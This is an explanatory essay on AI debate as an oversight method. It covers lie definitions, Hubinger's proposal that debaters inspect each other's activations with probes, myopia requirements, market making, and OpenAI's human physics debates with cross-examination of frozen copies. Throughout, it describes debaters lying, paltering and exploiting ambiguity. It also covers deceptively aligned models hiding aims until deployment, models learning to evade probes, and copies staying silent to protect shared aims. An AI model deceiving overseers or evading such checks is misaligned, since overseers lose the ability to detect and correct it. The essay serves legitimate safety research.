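# Whether AI debate with interpretability checks can detect lying

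## How AI debate works and what counts as a lie

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, decides who won. Much of the training of AI models relies on people rating a model's outputs, and the ratings stop being useful once the raters can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way around this problem, which researchers call the problem of scalable oversight. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still describes debate as one of the primary approaches to it.

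A debater earns its reward by persuading, which it can do without being honest. Irving and colleagues concede that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They rely on the opponent to counter this, since it is rewarded for exposing whatever the first debater gets wrong.

### The debate game

Both debaters receive the same question. Each states an answer (the two may give the same one), and they then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction that can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Each debater learns through repeated play to raise its own chance of winning. Developers can use copies of one model as both debaters to keep them evenly matched,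 because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent has no means of refuting. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, since the debates were meant to teach the model to open with an answer that would hold up under debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that Bali is impossible because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because it doesn't expect any further argument to change the judge's mind. The judge then has to decide only a small factual question about passports, rather than compare all possible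 destinations.

The debaters leave many points unmentioned, such as Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. That would be harsh in a human conversation, where people learn from each other as they talk. But the full tree of points and counterpoints is far too large to show anyone, and a single path through it is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters make their best move at every step.

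The method depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Counting primes is the clearest example. Suppose Alice misstates how many primes there are up to some enormous number x. Alice must also give the count up to x/2, which implies a count for each half, and if the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. Alice can therefore avoid being caught only by giving the true count at the start. If x is 2ⁿ, the game takes about n rounds, whereas a judge checking every number would have to check 2ⁿ of them.

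Irving and colleagues extend this reasoning to a theorem. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, computations whose length grows moderately with the size of the question) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who only checks a single proposed answer can settle problems in NP, a class most computer scientists think is smaller. Irving and colleagues allow the debaters unlimited computing power in the theorem, and they offer it as an analogy, not as a forecast of what trained models will do.

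The claim needs testing outside mathematics. The judge in the paper's one experiment was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. They could not lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose misleading pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games when both debaters had to commit beforehand to the digit they would argue for. It won only 74.4% without that commitment, because the dishonest debater could change its answer as pixels were revealed.

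A liar has more options in natural language, but each lie still has to fit with everything around it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web post that accompanied the paper, describes informal games in which people argued over whether a photograph, hidden from the judge, showed a cat or a dog. The honest player points to the cat's green eye. The liar has to call it a blade of grass and then explain why there is no more green above or below it. Honest players tended to win, and the organisers usually slowed the judge's questions to give the liar a chance.

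*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) points out that a simple lie is sometimes easier to make convincing than a complicated truth. Recent results do not settle whether debate favors the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, in one condition, debate raised accuracy for GPT-5.2 from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered it for Claude Sonnet 4 as judge from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

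Both 2018 games assigned one player the false side. In the full proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so nobody has to lie. Assigning sides is convenient in an experiment because the honest player's win rate then shows directly whether honesty is the better strategy. But it also makes it harder to say whether a debater's false statement counts as a lie.

### What the judge cannot see

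The judge works from text because a person can read it. A language model is a neural network that turns words into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces the next piece of text. The numbers in between are the model's activations, which a person can't interpret in raw form. So when Bob states that an expedited passport takes two weeks, the judge can't tell whether his activations represented two weeks or eight. This matters mainly when Alice has no refutation and the judge must decide how far to trust Bob, because a false figure she can refute loses regardless of what Bob's activations represented.

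Interpretability tools are methods for reading what a model represents or computes from its internal activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the common working assumption that models encode many properties as directions in the space of activations, so that the presence of a property shifts the activations in a characteristic way. A probe is a tool for detecting that shift. To build one, researchers run a model on texts they have labelled, for example as true or false, record the activations, and fit a simple classifier to them, often a weighted sum with a cut-off. The classifier can then classify new text from the activations alone. To detect lies, researchers either use a truth probe to look for mismatches between what the model appears to represent as true and what it states, or train a probe directly on examples of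 honest and deceptive text.

Such a probe may not detect anything like a belief. Williams and colleagues cite an objection by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who found that existing truth probes generalised poorly and argued that information in a model's activations counts as a belief only if the model uses it. For example, Bob's activations might contain information about the correct passport timetable, learned in training, without that information affecting what Bob said. A probe that detected it would wrongly classify Bob's statement as a lie.

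Irving and colleagues had already suggested giving each debater its opponent's activations from earlier turns. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". That qualification is important because Alice might find "eight weeks" represented in Bob's activations and still have to convince a judge who reads only text. Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal builds on the same idea by adding interpretability tools and letting each debater question earlier copies of its opponent.

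### What counts as a lie

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that they believe it. Under this definition, a statement can be a lie even if it is true or nobody believes it. In a Sartre story the entry cites, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He is sure the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there.

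This definition is hard to apply to AI systems because people dispute whether models have beliefs and intentions at all. Under a more cautious version, a debater lies when it makes a statement that it internally represents as false in order to get the judge to believe it. Requiring an aim to convince the judge excludes fiction and jokes, but it is less clear whether a debater arguing an assigned side is lying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which a guard hides a security breach from the President, and the model's reply included stage directions about its posture and steady gaze, as if it were writing a story. An actor's audience knows the lines are invented, whereas a debate judge is trying to find out which debater is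 right, and the debater's reward depends on the judge getting it wrong. A debater that defends an assigned answer it internally represents as false therefore lies under the cautious definition, though what happens inside the model may look quite unlike what happens when it lies for its own ends.

### Five ways a debater can go wrong

Variants of the passport dispute show what a check on lying would have to handle. In the simplest one, Bob's computation represents the answer as eight weeks, but Bob says two. Bob has lied, and there is at least a mismatch for a lie detector to find.

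Suppose Bob learned the two-week figure from an old web page, and the passport office has since closed its fast track. Bob's statement is false, but he internally represents it as true, so he is not lying and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it. Alice could still win the debate by producing the current timetable.

Bob can also mislead without saying anything false. He can truthfully say that the fast track takes two weeks, but leave out that the office has no appointments until after the departure date. Philosophers call this a palter. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for a fortnight, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. On the traditional definition she has not lied, although some philosophers would count any statement made with intent to deceive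 as a lie. Irving and colleagues relied on the opponent to expose palters, and suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once it has been exposed.

Long arguments raise a different difficulty. Suppose Alice produces a budget of several hundred lines that makes Alaska the cheapest choice. The total is wrong, but neither debater can find the faulty line. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls this an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a flaw that neither debater can locate with a feasible amount of computation. In the classic game, Bob loses because he fails to name the flaw. If Alice represents the total as false, she lies when she states it, but the individual lines are not lies because she does not represent any particular one as false. If she represents the total as correct, the whole budget is an honest mistake.

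Finally, Alice may give the right answer, support it with true statements and win while serving an aim the judge knows nothing about. There are many true things to say for Alaska, and Alice might keep choosing the ones that favour a particular airline. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this freedom, which exists because different arguments can lead to the same correct verdict. The more serious version is deceptive alignment, a term from Hubinger and others (2019) for a model that behaves well in training to preserve other aims. Such a model has good reason to debate honestly throughout training, and Buhl and colleagues warn that it could undo the assurance gained from debate once developers deploy it. None of its statements about holidays is a lie, and it would be lying only if someone asked about its aims and it denied having others.

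### Deception by effect and by intention

Deception is broader than lying, and researchers in this field disagree over whether to define it by its effect on the listener or by the speaker's aim. Kenton and colleagues define it by its effect. On their account, an AI system deceives when a person responds to its signal or silence in a way that would suit a particular situation, that situation does not hold, and the response benefits the system. This definition does not require ascribing intentions to a machine. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, also sets intentions aside and looks at whether the receiver forms false beliefs and acts on them to the system's advantage.

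The condition about benefit comes from a definition of deceptive signals among animals, and Kenton and colleagues find it useful because it separates deception from error. In a debate it barely separates them, because a debater benefits from any falsehood that persuades the judge. Bob's use of an outdated web page would therefore count as deception whenever the judge believed him.

On the other side, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Smith and colleagues also reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief to achieve something. Their definition includes a bluffing poker player, because the bluff depends on what the player thinks the opponent will conclude, but excludes a stick insect that fools predators. Williams and colleagues observe that anyone who hopes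 to detect deception from a model's internals has already taken this side, since activations could not reveal an effect on the listener. The two approaches classify the passport variants differently.

| What the debater does | Is it a lie? | Deception by effect? | Deception by intention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States what it represents as false | Yes | Yes, if the judge is misled and the debater gains | Yes |
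| States a falsehood it represents as true | No | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Says true things that mislead | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if it means to mislead |
| Gives an argument whose flaw it cannot locate | Only the conclusion, and only if it represents that as false | Yes, if the judge accepts a false conclusion and the debater gains | Only if it represents the conclusion as false |
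| Argues honestly while pursuing a hidden aim | No | Not about the question; possibly about the debater | Not about the question; about the debater, if it means to pass as having no other aim |

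## The proposal to let debaters inspect each other

Evan Hubinger designed his version of debate to catch failures that a transcript may never show. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), he asks two questions about the safety of each training scheme he compares. The first, which he calls outer alignment, is whether people would like a model that really pursued its training objective. The second, inner alignment, is whether training would produce such a model or one that only behaves as if it had that objective. Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that most writing on schemes of this kind had neglected inner alignment. To address it in debate, he proposed letting the debaters inspect each other's internals.

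### Which copy inspects which

Developers begin with self-play, in which two copies of one model, called Alice and Bob, debate before a human judge and training rewards the winner. They then let each debater question earlier copies of its opponent and show the judge the answers. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes this procedure, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI. Finally, developers give both debaters interpretability tools, though Hubinger doesn't specify which ones. A debater can then win by showing the judge evidence of "problematic cognition" in the other.

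Alice speaks first (Alice₁), Bob replies (Bob₁), Alice answers him (Alice₂), and Bob answers again (Bob₂). In Hubinger's diagrams, Bob₂ questions Alice₁, and Alice₂ inspects the internals of Bob₁. Alice₁ is the model as it was when it made the opening statement, so it has no information about Bob's reply. If the rules allow both questioning and inspection, a debater can use either on its opponent as it was at any earlier point in the debate. Because debaters can inspect only earlier turns, no opponent examines the last statement unless the rules add another turn.

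Under Hubinger's proposal, a debater can win by exposing any deceptive or catastrophic behaviour in its opponent, even if that behaviour has nothing to do with the question. If Alice proves that Bob means to sabotage something after deployment, she wins even if Bob is right that Bali is the better holiday. In such cases, the verdict is a poor guide to the right answer. Developers who plan to rely on the model's opening answer after training would have to record why each debater won.

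### One debate, worked through

Suppose the judge in the passport dispute cannot look up the current processing time. Alice₁ proposes Alaska. Bob₁ proposes Bali and says that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The developers save Bob's state at that point, including the transcript he had read and the activations he produced while writing.

Alice₂ runs her tools on Bob₁. Suppose a truth probe gives "two weeks" a score of 0.1, while statements Bob represents as true usually score above 0.7. A second tool compares Bob's activations with those that known phrases produce, and the closest match is "eight weeks". Alice tells the judge that Bob represented the wait as eight weeks when he said two.

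The judge can check some of this without trusting Alice. Anyone can run the same tools on the saved copy and see whether she reported the output correctly. The judge can also have a copy of Bob make true and false statements about passports that are easy to look up, and see whether the probe separates them. Alice can also ask a fresh copy of Bob₁ how long the fast track takes, and the judge can read the answer. If it is eight weeks, the judge can see the contradiction in the text without using the tools.

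Suppose it answers two. The case then depends on what the activations mean, and Bob₂ can easily reply that the ordinary service takes eight weeks. Someone who honestly says that the fast track takes two weeks may well be comparing it with the slower service. The low score could also have an innocent cause, such as a probe that works badly on sentences about time. The judge can't tell from the numbers which interpretation is right.

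Alice can propose a test in which a copy of Bob₁ writes about the fast track in a context where the ordinary service doesn't come up. Bob has to say beforehand what the tools should show if his explanation is right. If "eight weeks" still appears, his explanation looks weaker. The judge then only has to assess a small experiment.

Even a clear result would only establish what Bob represented internally. The passport office may have sped up since Bob learned his figure, so the fast track could take two weeks even though Bob was lying when he said so. A judge who ruled out Bali because Bob lied would then be making a mistake.

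### What would make a reading contestable

Hubinger doesn't explain how a judge should assess evidence of this kind. Geoffrey Irving had discussed the problem a year earlier, in Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He told his interviewer, Lucas Perry, that he could always claim Perry was having a malicious thought, but the claim would be useless in a debate because it was "not a falsifiable statement". Irving suggested that with good interpretability tools, Bob could point into Alice's thoughts and say, "She really thought X even though she said Y."

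Pointing something out to the judge works well when the judge can understand it. In one of Irving's examples, a debater writes a 300-page book with a malicious argument buried in the middle, and the opponent wins by directing the judge to that passage. In another, a debater gives a false definition of a class of computing problems, and the opponent refers the judge to Wikipedia. No such reference work exists for a model's activations, so the judge has only a tool and someone's account of what its output means.

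The account comes from a debater whose reward depends on persuading the judge. If the judge can't tell a true accusation from a false one, both earn the same reward, and an honest Bob has no protection against false accusations. The original argument for debate was that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Inspection works only if the same is true of claims about activations, and Hubinger gives no argument that it is.

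Some rules would at least give the accused debater a fair chance. Both debaters could have the same tools and the same saved copies, so that Bob can rerun Alice's analysis and look for results she left out. The rules could also require Alice to name the part of the computation she relies on and predict what a new test will show. The judge, rather than the debaters, could choose the test cases.

A remark by Irving about statistics suggests how to choose the statements for testing a probe. To check the claim that people are 1.6 metres tall on average, a judge can pick a person at random and score the claim by the squared difference between that person's height and 1.6 metres. Alice's claim that her probe separates Bob's true statements from his false ones is also statistical, so the judge could score the probe on statements drawn at random from a collection with known answers. This would stop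 Alice from presenting only the probe's successes.

This helps only where the judge has known answers. It would work for facts about passports, but nobody has a reliable collection of examples for something like "Bob is being careful because he thinks this is a test". Alice might also become good at reading activations without being able to explain how. Training rewards her when an accusation succeeds, so she may pick up on a pattern that went with lying in thousands of earlier debates. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people at OpenAI, describes this as a general weakness of debate in an interview with the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021). She says that if a model relies on a rule of thumb that worked on all its training data, it is unclear how a judge could check the rule without going through the data.

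Irving expected the difficulty to grow as models became more advanced. An advanced system's thoughts will probably be advanced too, he said, so people may need debate or amplification (a related method that breaks a question into easier sub-questions) just to describe them. An account of Bob's activations might then be an obfuscated argument, made up of several hundred small readings with one error that neither debater can find. Irving said in 2019 that researchers had not really solved the problem of combining interpretability with debate.

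### The case for letting debaters inspect

Even so, the judge also needs to know why a model makes an argument, which the text doesn't show. Irving wanted to find this out because a model trained to win debates might learn a great deal about the world and end up with goals of its own. Two models could make the same case for Alaska, word for word, even if only one of them was trying to help an airline.

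Barnes gives a more serious version in the AXRP interview. A model recommends a plan, and its critic alleges that the real reason is that the plan would give the model a lot of power. The judge penalises the plan if the critic can substantiate this, and accepts it if the critic can't and the plan otherwise looks good. A critic who has only the text will often have little proof, and inspecting the model could supply some. But under Barnes's rule, a hidden aim goes unpunished whenever the inspection tools are too weak to reveal it.

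Using debaters as inspectors also makes the workload manageable. A large model's activations contain far more than a person could read, and most of it is irrelevant to the dispute. Irving expected strong debaters to behave like expert Go players, who concentrate on the few moves that matter. Since Alice and Bob are copies of one model, the inspector is also about as capable as the model it inspects.

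In the same overview, Hubinger considers a simpler scheme in which people apply interpretability tools to a model after training. He thinks this is unlikely to catch deceptive alignment, because a model that is actively trying to trick the tools could be very hard to read. He would rather build the check into training, so that deception never develops. Debate with inspection does this, because a debater loses reward when the other debater catches it deceiving.

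The design also suits the methods that developers use to train game-playing systems. Irving liked debate partly because it is a zero-sum game for two players who both see everything, and algorithms for such games work comparatively well. Letting debaters see each other's activations would bring debate closer to that kind of game. Hubinger cites the success of self-play in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. Unlike those games, debate needs a person to decide who won, which limits how many rounds a model can play. Hubinger mentions, with some caution, that developers could train another model to predict the judge's decisions. In debates with inspection, that model would have to learn from people which readings of activations to believe, and people have little experience of judging such readings.

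### The debater who must defend the wrong answer

Hubinger's own first doubt is that Bob has to argue for something he doesn't believe if Alice chooses her answer well. Alice may choose whichever answer gives her the best chance of winning, and Bob has to defend the next most probable one.

Current experiments instruct debaters to argue assigned positions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the prompt gives each debater a statement to defend, states that winning is the primary objective and forbids the debater to concede. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) has one language model argue that the culprit in a detective story is guilty, while another argues that an innocent suspect is.

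If the debaters can inspect each other and any debater who deceives loses, Alice₂ can win without defending Alaska. She examines Bob₁ and finds that he represents Alaska as the better choice. The verdict will often be correct, since Bob has the worse answer. But he and Alice are copies of one model and probably share its mistakes. If the model is wrong about Alaska, Bob's activations will support the wrong answer.

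The effect on training is worse, because Bob loses for doing what the game requires and can't concede or switch sides. He can improve his results only by coming to represent his assigned answer as true, or by making his representations harder to read. Developers would also learn little from the accusations, since Bob would set off the check in almost every debate where he was assigned the wrong answer, whether or not he had aims of his own.

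Returning to the original rules, which allow debaters to agree, would remove the compulsion. But nobody would then challenge an answer that both debaters wrongly believed, and two copies of one model might agree often.

Hubinger suggests a narrower prohibition, based on per-episode myopia. An episode is one complete debate, and its steps are the individual statements. A debater has per-episode myopia if it cares only about its reward in the current debate. A myopic Bob may still lie in favor of Bali, since that could win him this debate, but he lacks the motive that deceptive alignment depends on, which is to behave well now in order to protect an aim he can pursue later.

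He explains the connection in the Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. A model might learn in training to value going through blue doors. If it discovers that other episodes also contain blue doors, it will probably care about those too. It then has a motive to hide this interest until training is over, because developers who noticed it would train it away. A model that cared only about the present episode would gain nothing by waiting.

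In the interview, Hubinger proposes that a debater wins by showing that its opponent is non-myopic. In the passport debate, this rule distinguishes two findings that a general ban on deception would treat alike. If Alice finds that Bob internally represented the wait as eight weeks, the judge can weigh that as evidence about passports. If she finds that Bob chose his words to influence what happens after the debate, he loses. The rule therefore solves the problem of the assigned side, at least in theory. It doesn't address ordinary lies, since a perfectly myopic Bob will tell any lie he expects to get away with, and the judge still depends on Alice to expose those.

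The condition is hard to enforce. Developers usually reward each debate separately, but Hubinger points out that this only selects for models that behave, during training, as if they cared about nothing beyond the current debate. A good debater has to plan several statements ahead, so an inspector would have to find out whether the planning stops at the end of the debate, not just whether the debater plans. Hubinger calls this very difficult in *AI safety via market making* (2020), which describes a later variant of the proposal.

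Asking debaters to do the checking is also circular, because they would be most reliable as inspectors when the model was already myopic. If Bob has aims that extend beyond the debate, Alice, as his copy, probably has them too. She would have reason to keep quiet, because exposing Bob would lead developers to train those aims out of both of them. A myopic Alice would expose him to win the debate. A reader of the blog version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* raised a similar worry about a different scheme, in which an earlier version of a model helps people examine a later one. The earlier version might work out why the later one was hiding its goals and decide to do the same. Hubinger replied that a myopic model should never conclude that deception is a good strategy, so people might prevent this by verifying that the model is myopic, though they would still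 need a way to do so.

### A variant with an easier condition

*AI safety via market making* keeps questioning and inspection but replaces debate with a different game. One model predicts what a person will eventually think about a question. A second model, the adversary, writes whatever will move the person furthest from that prediction. They repeat this until the predictions stop changing. Developers then deploy the predictor and discard the adversary.

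Each of the adversary's arguments comes with a copy of the adversary saved when it wrote that argument. Suppose the adversary persuades the person to choose Bali with the false two-week figure. On the next turn, it earns reward for changing the person's mind again, which it can do by inspecting the saved copy and exposing its own lie. Once the predictor learns to predict the exposure, the lie no longer shifts the final prediction, so the adversary has no incentive to tell it. Hubinger concedes that this discourages only lies that inspection would catch.

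The advantage comes from how the models are rewarded. Each is supposed to optimize only for its current step, so developers can require per-step myopia, meaning no planning beyond the current output. An inspector then only has to detect whether a model plans further ahead, which Hubinger expects to be considerably easier than measuring how far ahead it plans. The adversary also has no assigned answer to defend, though it still benefits from any falsehood that goes unnoticed.

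But the saved copies are of the adversary, while developers deploy the predictor. Hubinger acknowledges that inspecting the adversary does nothing to stop the predictor from becoming deceptive. He therefore adds a person who, with the predictor's help, checks both models for non-myopic planning, including the predictor itself. He says developers could also add a separate overseer to ordinary debate.

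### Where examples of deception would come from

Hubinger's other difficulty is how debaters would learn to inspect each other. They would need to learn how to read another model, that doing so can win debates, and which bad behaviour to look for. They would learn this from successful inspections. If the behaviour is deception, learning to find it seems to require deceptive models, which the scheme is meant to prevent.

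Developers could deliberately train models that lie, and researchers have since done so to test lie detectors. Hubinger accepted in the Future of Life Institute interview that training would probably require something like this. Debate is also an easy way to produce lies, because a debater can be assigned the false side. For experiments with people, Irving proposed finding two experts who agree on an answer and flipping a coin to decide which of them must argue against it. Because the experts have already given their view, the organisers know who is lying.

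Developers could do the same with a model by asking for its answer, assigning it the opposite one and recording its activations as it argues. Asking first is important because a debater told to accuse an innocent suspect in a detective story may not have worked out who committed the crime, in which case its false accusation would be a bad example of a lie.

From such examples, Alice would learn to recognise a debater that has been instructed to argue against its own answer. This skill might not transfer to a deceptively aligned model, which has no such instruction and may be telling the truth about the question being debated. Hubinger mentions a less drastic option than producing deceptive models, which is to produce non-myopic ones and have the debaters detect the non-myopia. Population-based training, which selects models by their reward across many episodes, might produce such models.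 They would be closer to deceptively aligned models than the instructed debaters are, but a model that cares about later episodes and doesn't hide this is presumably easier to detect than one that hides it.

The same training could also teach debaters to hide their aims. Every time Alice catches Bob, training changes the model that plays both parts. The next Bob may be harder to catch, either because he has fewer hidden aims or because he conceals them better. Hubinger raises this possibility in the interview and leaves it open. The blog version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes the same risk in a related scheme, where a model could learn to pass the overseer's check without meeting the condition the check was supposed to enforce.

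## Debates between people and the questioning of earlier copies

The idea of questioning earlier copies came out of debates between people. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving had people play the AI systems, and changed the rules whenever somebody found a way to win by lying. Barnes and colleagues compare their problem to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Developers might use rules similar to those that got honest answers from the physicist to train a model that knows more than its supervisors. If no rules worked on human experts, training such a model would probably be difficult too.

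### The physics debates

Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued about it in front of a judge who didn't. One, Alice, defended the correct answer and had to be honest throughout. The other, Bob, defended a clearly worse answer. Because he understood the puzzle, Bob knew his answer was wrong and was lying when he told the judge it was right.

Most of the puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose problems require careful conceptual understanding but little mathematics. In one of them, the solver has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight in water and then becomes that much water.) The team looked for puzzles that smart, attentive judges often got wrong and that no single insight would settle. A question about slinkies proved unsuitable because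 videos showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the organisers could find a good explanation of why.

The target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most 10 minutes with the debate. The team's original plan was more conventional. Debaters would exchange free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team would then compare the workers' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, and debates still failed when the team brought in very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each one and could talk to the debaters. The team replaced these baselines with the 90% target, which was quicker to check and required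 honesty to have a large advantage.

Barnes and colleagues don't report reaching the target, and they give no figure for judges' accuracy under any version of the rules. Their standard was also partly subjective, since they wanted dishonest answers to feel "fundamentally disadvantaged" to the people taking part. Barnes later told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, which she also described as fiddling around. The work is more convincing as a search for ways to win by lying than as a test of whether debate works. One clear example is enough to show that a trick exists, but showing that liars usually lose would take many debates and a count of the results.

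### How the liars escaped

In the free-text debates, Bob could often avoid discussing the weak part of his case. In one exchange, Alice asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. Bob didn't want to answer, so he pretended not to understand and asked a question of his own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had dealt with. Bob also did well when he could choose how to break the problem down. He would pick a misleading approach and build it from individually true claims, and Alice would spend the debate attacking his argument instead of presenting hers.

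The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. Both debaters present their arguments at the same time, and each argument consists of two to four short claims and is at most 250 characters long. Each debater then objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other either accepts or challenges each objection. The next round covers only one of the challenged objections, so the dispute narrows to a small, specific claim. Whoever wins on that claim wins the debate. The team let Bob choose which objection to pursue, because rules that worked even then would be more trustworthy.

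The narrower format also made it easier to mislead with ambiguous terms, because nobody can define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters. In one debate, Bob argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but it only fills space that the air used to occupy, so nothing spills. The water would spill if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't.

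Bob needs both steps of his argument, but neither meaning makes both of them true. He therefore waits to see which step Alice attacks before choosing a meaning. If she denies that the displacement increases, he says he meant the ice. If she denies that the water spills over, he says he meant the ice and the air. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

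To point out the switch, Alice has to remind the judge how Bob used the word earlier, explain the two meanings and show that they conflict, all in a few hundred characters and to someone who already finds displacement confusing. Barnes and colleagues write that this doesn't seem to work reliably. The judge also can't rule against every ambiguous debater, because Alice's claims are bound to be ambiguous at that length too. Even "weight" had two reasonable meanings in the iceberg debate, since the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up very slightly.

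### Questioning a frozen copy

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might want to use. She dropped this idea because nobody can prepare a reply to every question a hostile opponent might ask. She told Filan that Christiano had mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

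Under the resulting rules, a debater may ask a question instead of making an argument. Alice picks one of Bob's earlier claims, objections or answers and writes a question about it in at most 200 characters. The organisers then create a copy of Bob as he was immediately after writing that text, and the copy replies in at most 200 characters. Alice may repeat the question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time.

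Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about prime numbers. Bob claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, and Alice says there are 8. In the next round, they debate the number of primes up to 10, which Bob says is 5 and Alice says is 4. Bob supports his figure by counting 3 primes up to 5 and 2 more between 5 and 10. He has counted 5 twice, but each count seems right by itself because the first three primes are 2, 3 and 5, and the upper range contains 5 and 7 if it includes 5. If Alice disputes the upper count, Bob can say that the upper range includes 5, and if she objects that the ranges overlap, he can say that the upper range excludes it.

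Before objecting, Alice asks a copy of Bob to define "between 5 and 10" using <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so Bob's count of two is false and Alice objects to it. If the copy had included 5, she would have accepted both counts and objected to Bob adding them together. In either case, the judge only has to look at a few small numbers.

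In open debate, Bob can see what Alice is trying to show before he answers, but an earlier copy of him can't. If the copies always give the same answer, Alice attacks whichever step that answer makes false. If their answers vary, she shows the judge two that contradict each other. If each copy chose between two meanings by tossing a coin, ten copies would all agree only about once in 500 attempts, so Alice would almost always find a contradiction.

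Bob might also refuse to commit and say that neither meaning is quite right. Alice can then rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote his evasions. A debater who wouldn't say whether a claim is true should find it hard to rely on that claim later, because the opponent can show the judge the earlier answer. Barnes and colleagues concede that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rules.

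The instructions tell judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, and to treat anything both debaters agree on as true. Compelling evidence that Bob has lied or misled, such as a contradiction, should therefore lose him the debate. This is close to Hubinger's later rule that a debater wins by exposing deception. Judging this way is easier because finding one lie can be much simpler than weighing two complete cases. But models in training may both lie. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who rewarded only complete honesty would give a model no credit for becoming somewhat less dishonest, which could make honest strategies hard to learn.

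### What a consistent liar can still do

Questioning copies can also expose some misleading statements that don't depend on ambiguous words. In the version of the passport dispute where Bob kept quiet about the lack of appointments, Alice could ask a copy of him whether any are available in time. The copy would have to reveal the problem or lie outright. But Alice would need to suspect something to ask the question.

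An outright lie is harder to expose this way. If Bob says the fast track takes two weeks when he believes it takes eight, each of his copies can also say two. Alice learns his position but not what he believes, and she still has to refute him with other evidence. Bob would give the same answers if he were honestly mistaken. A model with a hidden aim could also deny having one every time someone asked, since a flat denial is easy to keep consistent.

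Letting the questioner choose among ten answers also creates a risk for honest debaters. Suppose an honest model words its answer carelessly one time in ten. A dishonest opponent who asks ten copies has about a 65% chance of getting at least one careless answer to quote. The judge could ask to see all ten answers, but would then have more to read.

The rules also assume that each debater knows what the other knows. One question was enough in the primes example because only one phrase was unclear. A longer argument may have far more unstated details than Alice has questions, so to attack the right step she needs to know in advance how Bob's copies would answer. When debaters have this knowledge of each other and unlimited computing power, cross-examination provably enlarges the class of problems that debate can settle.

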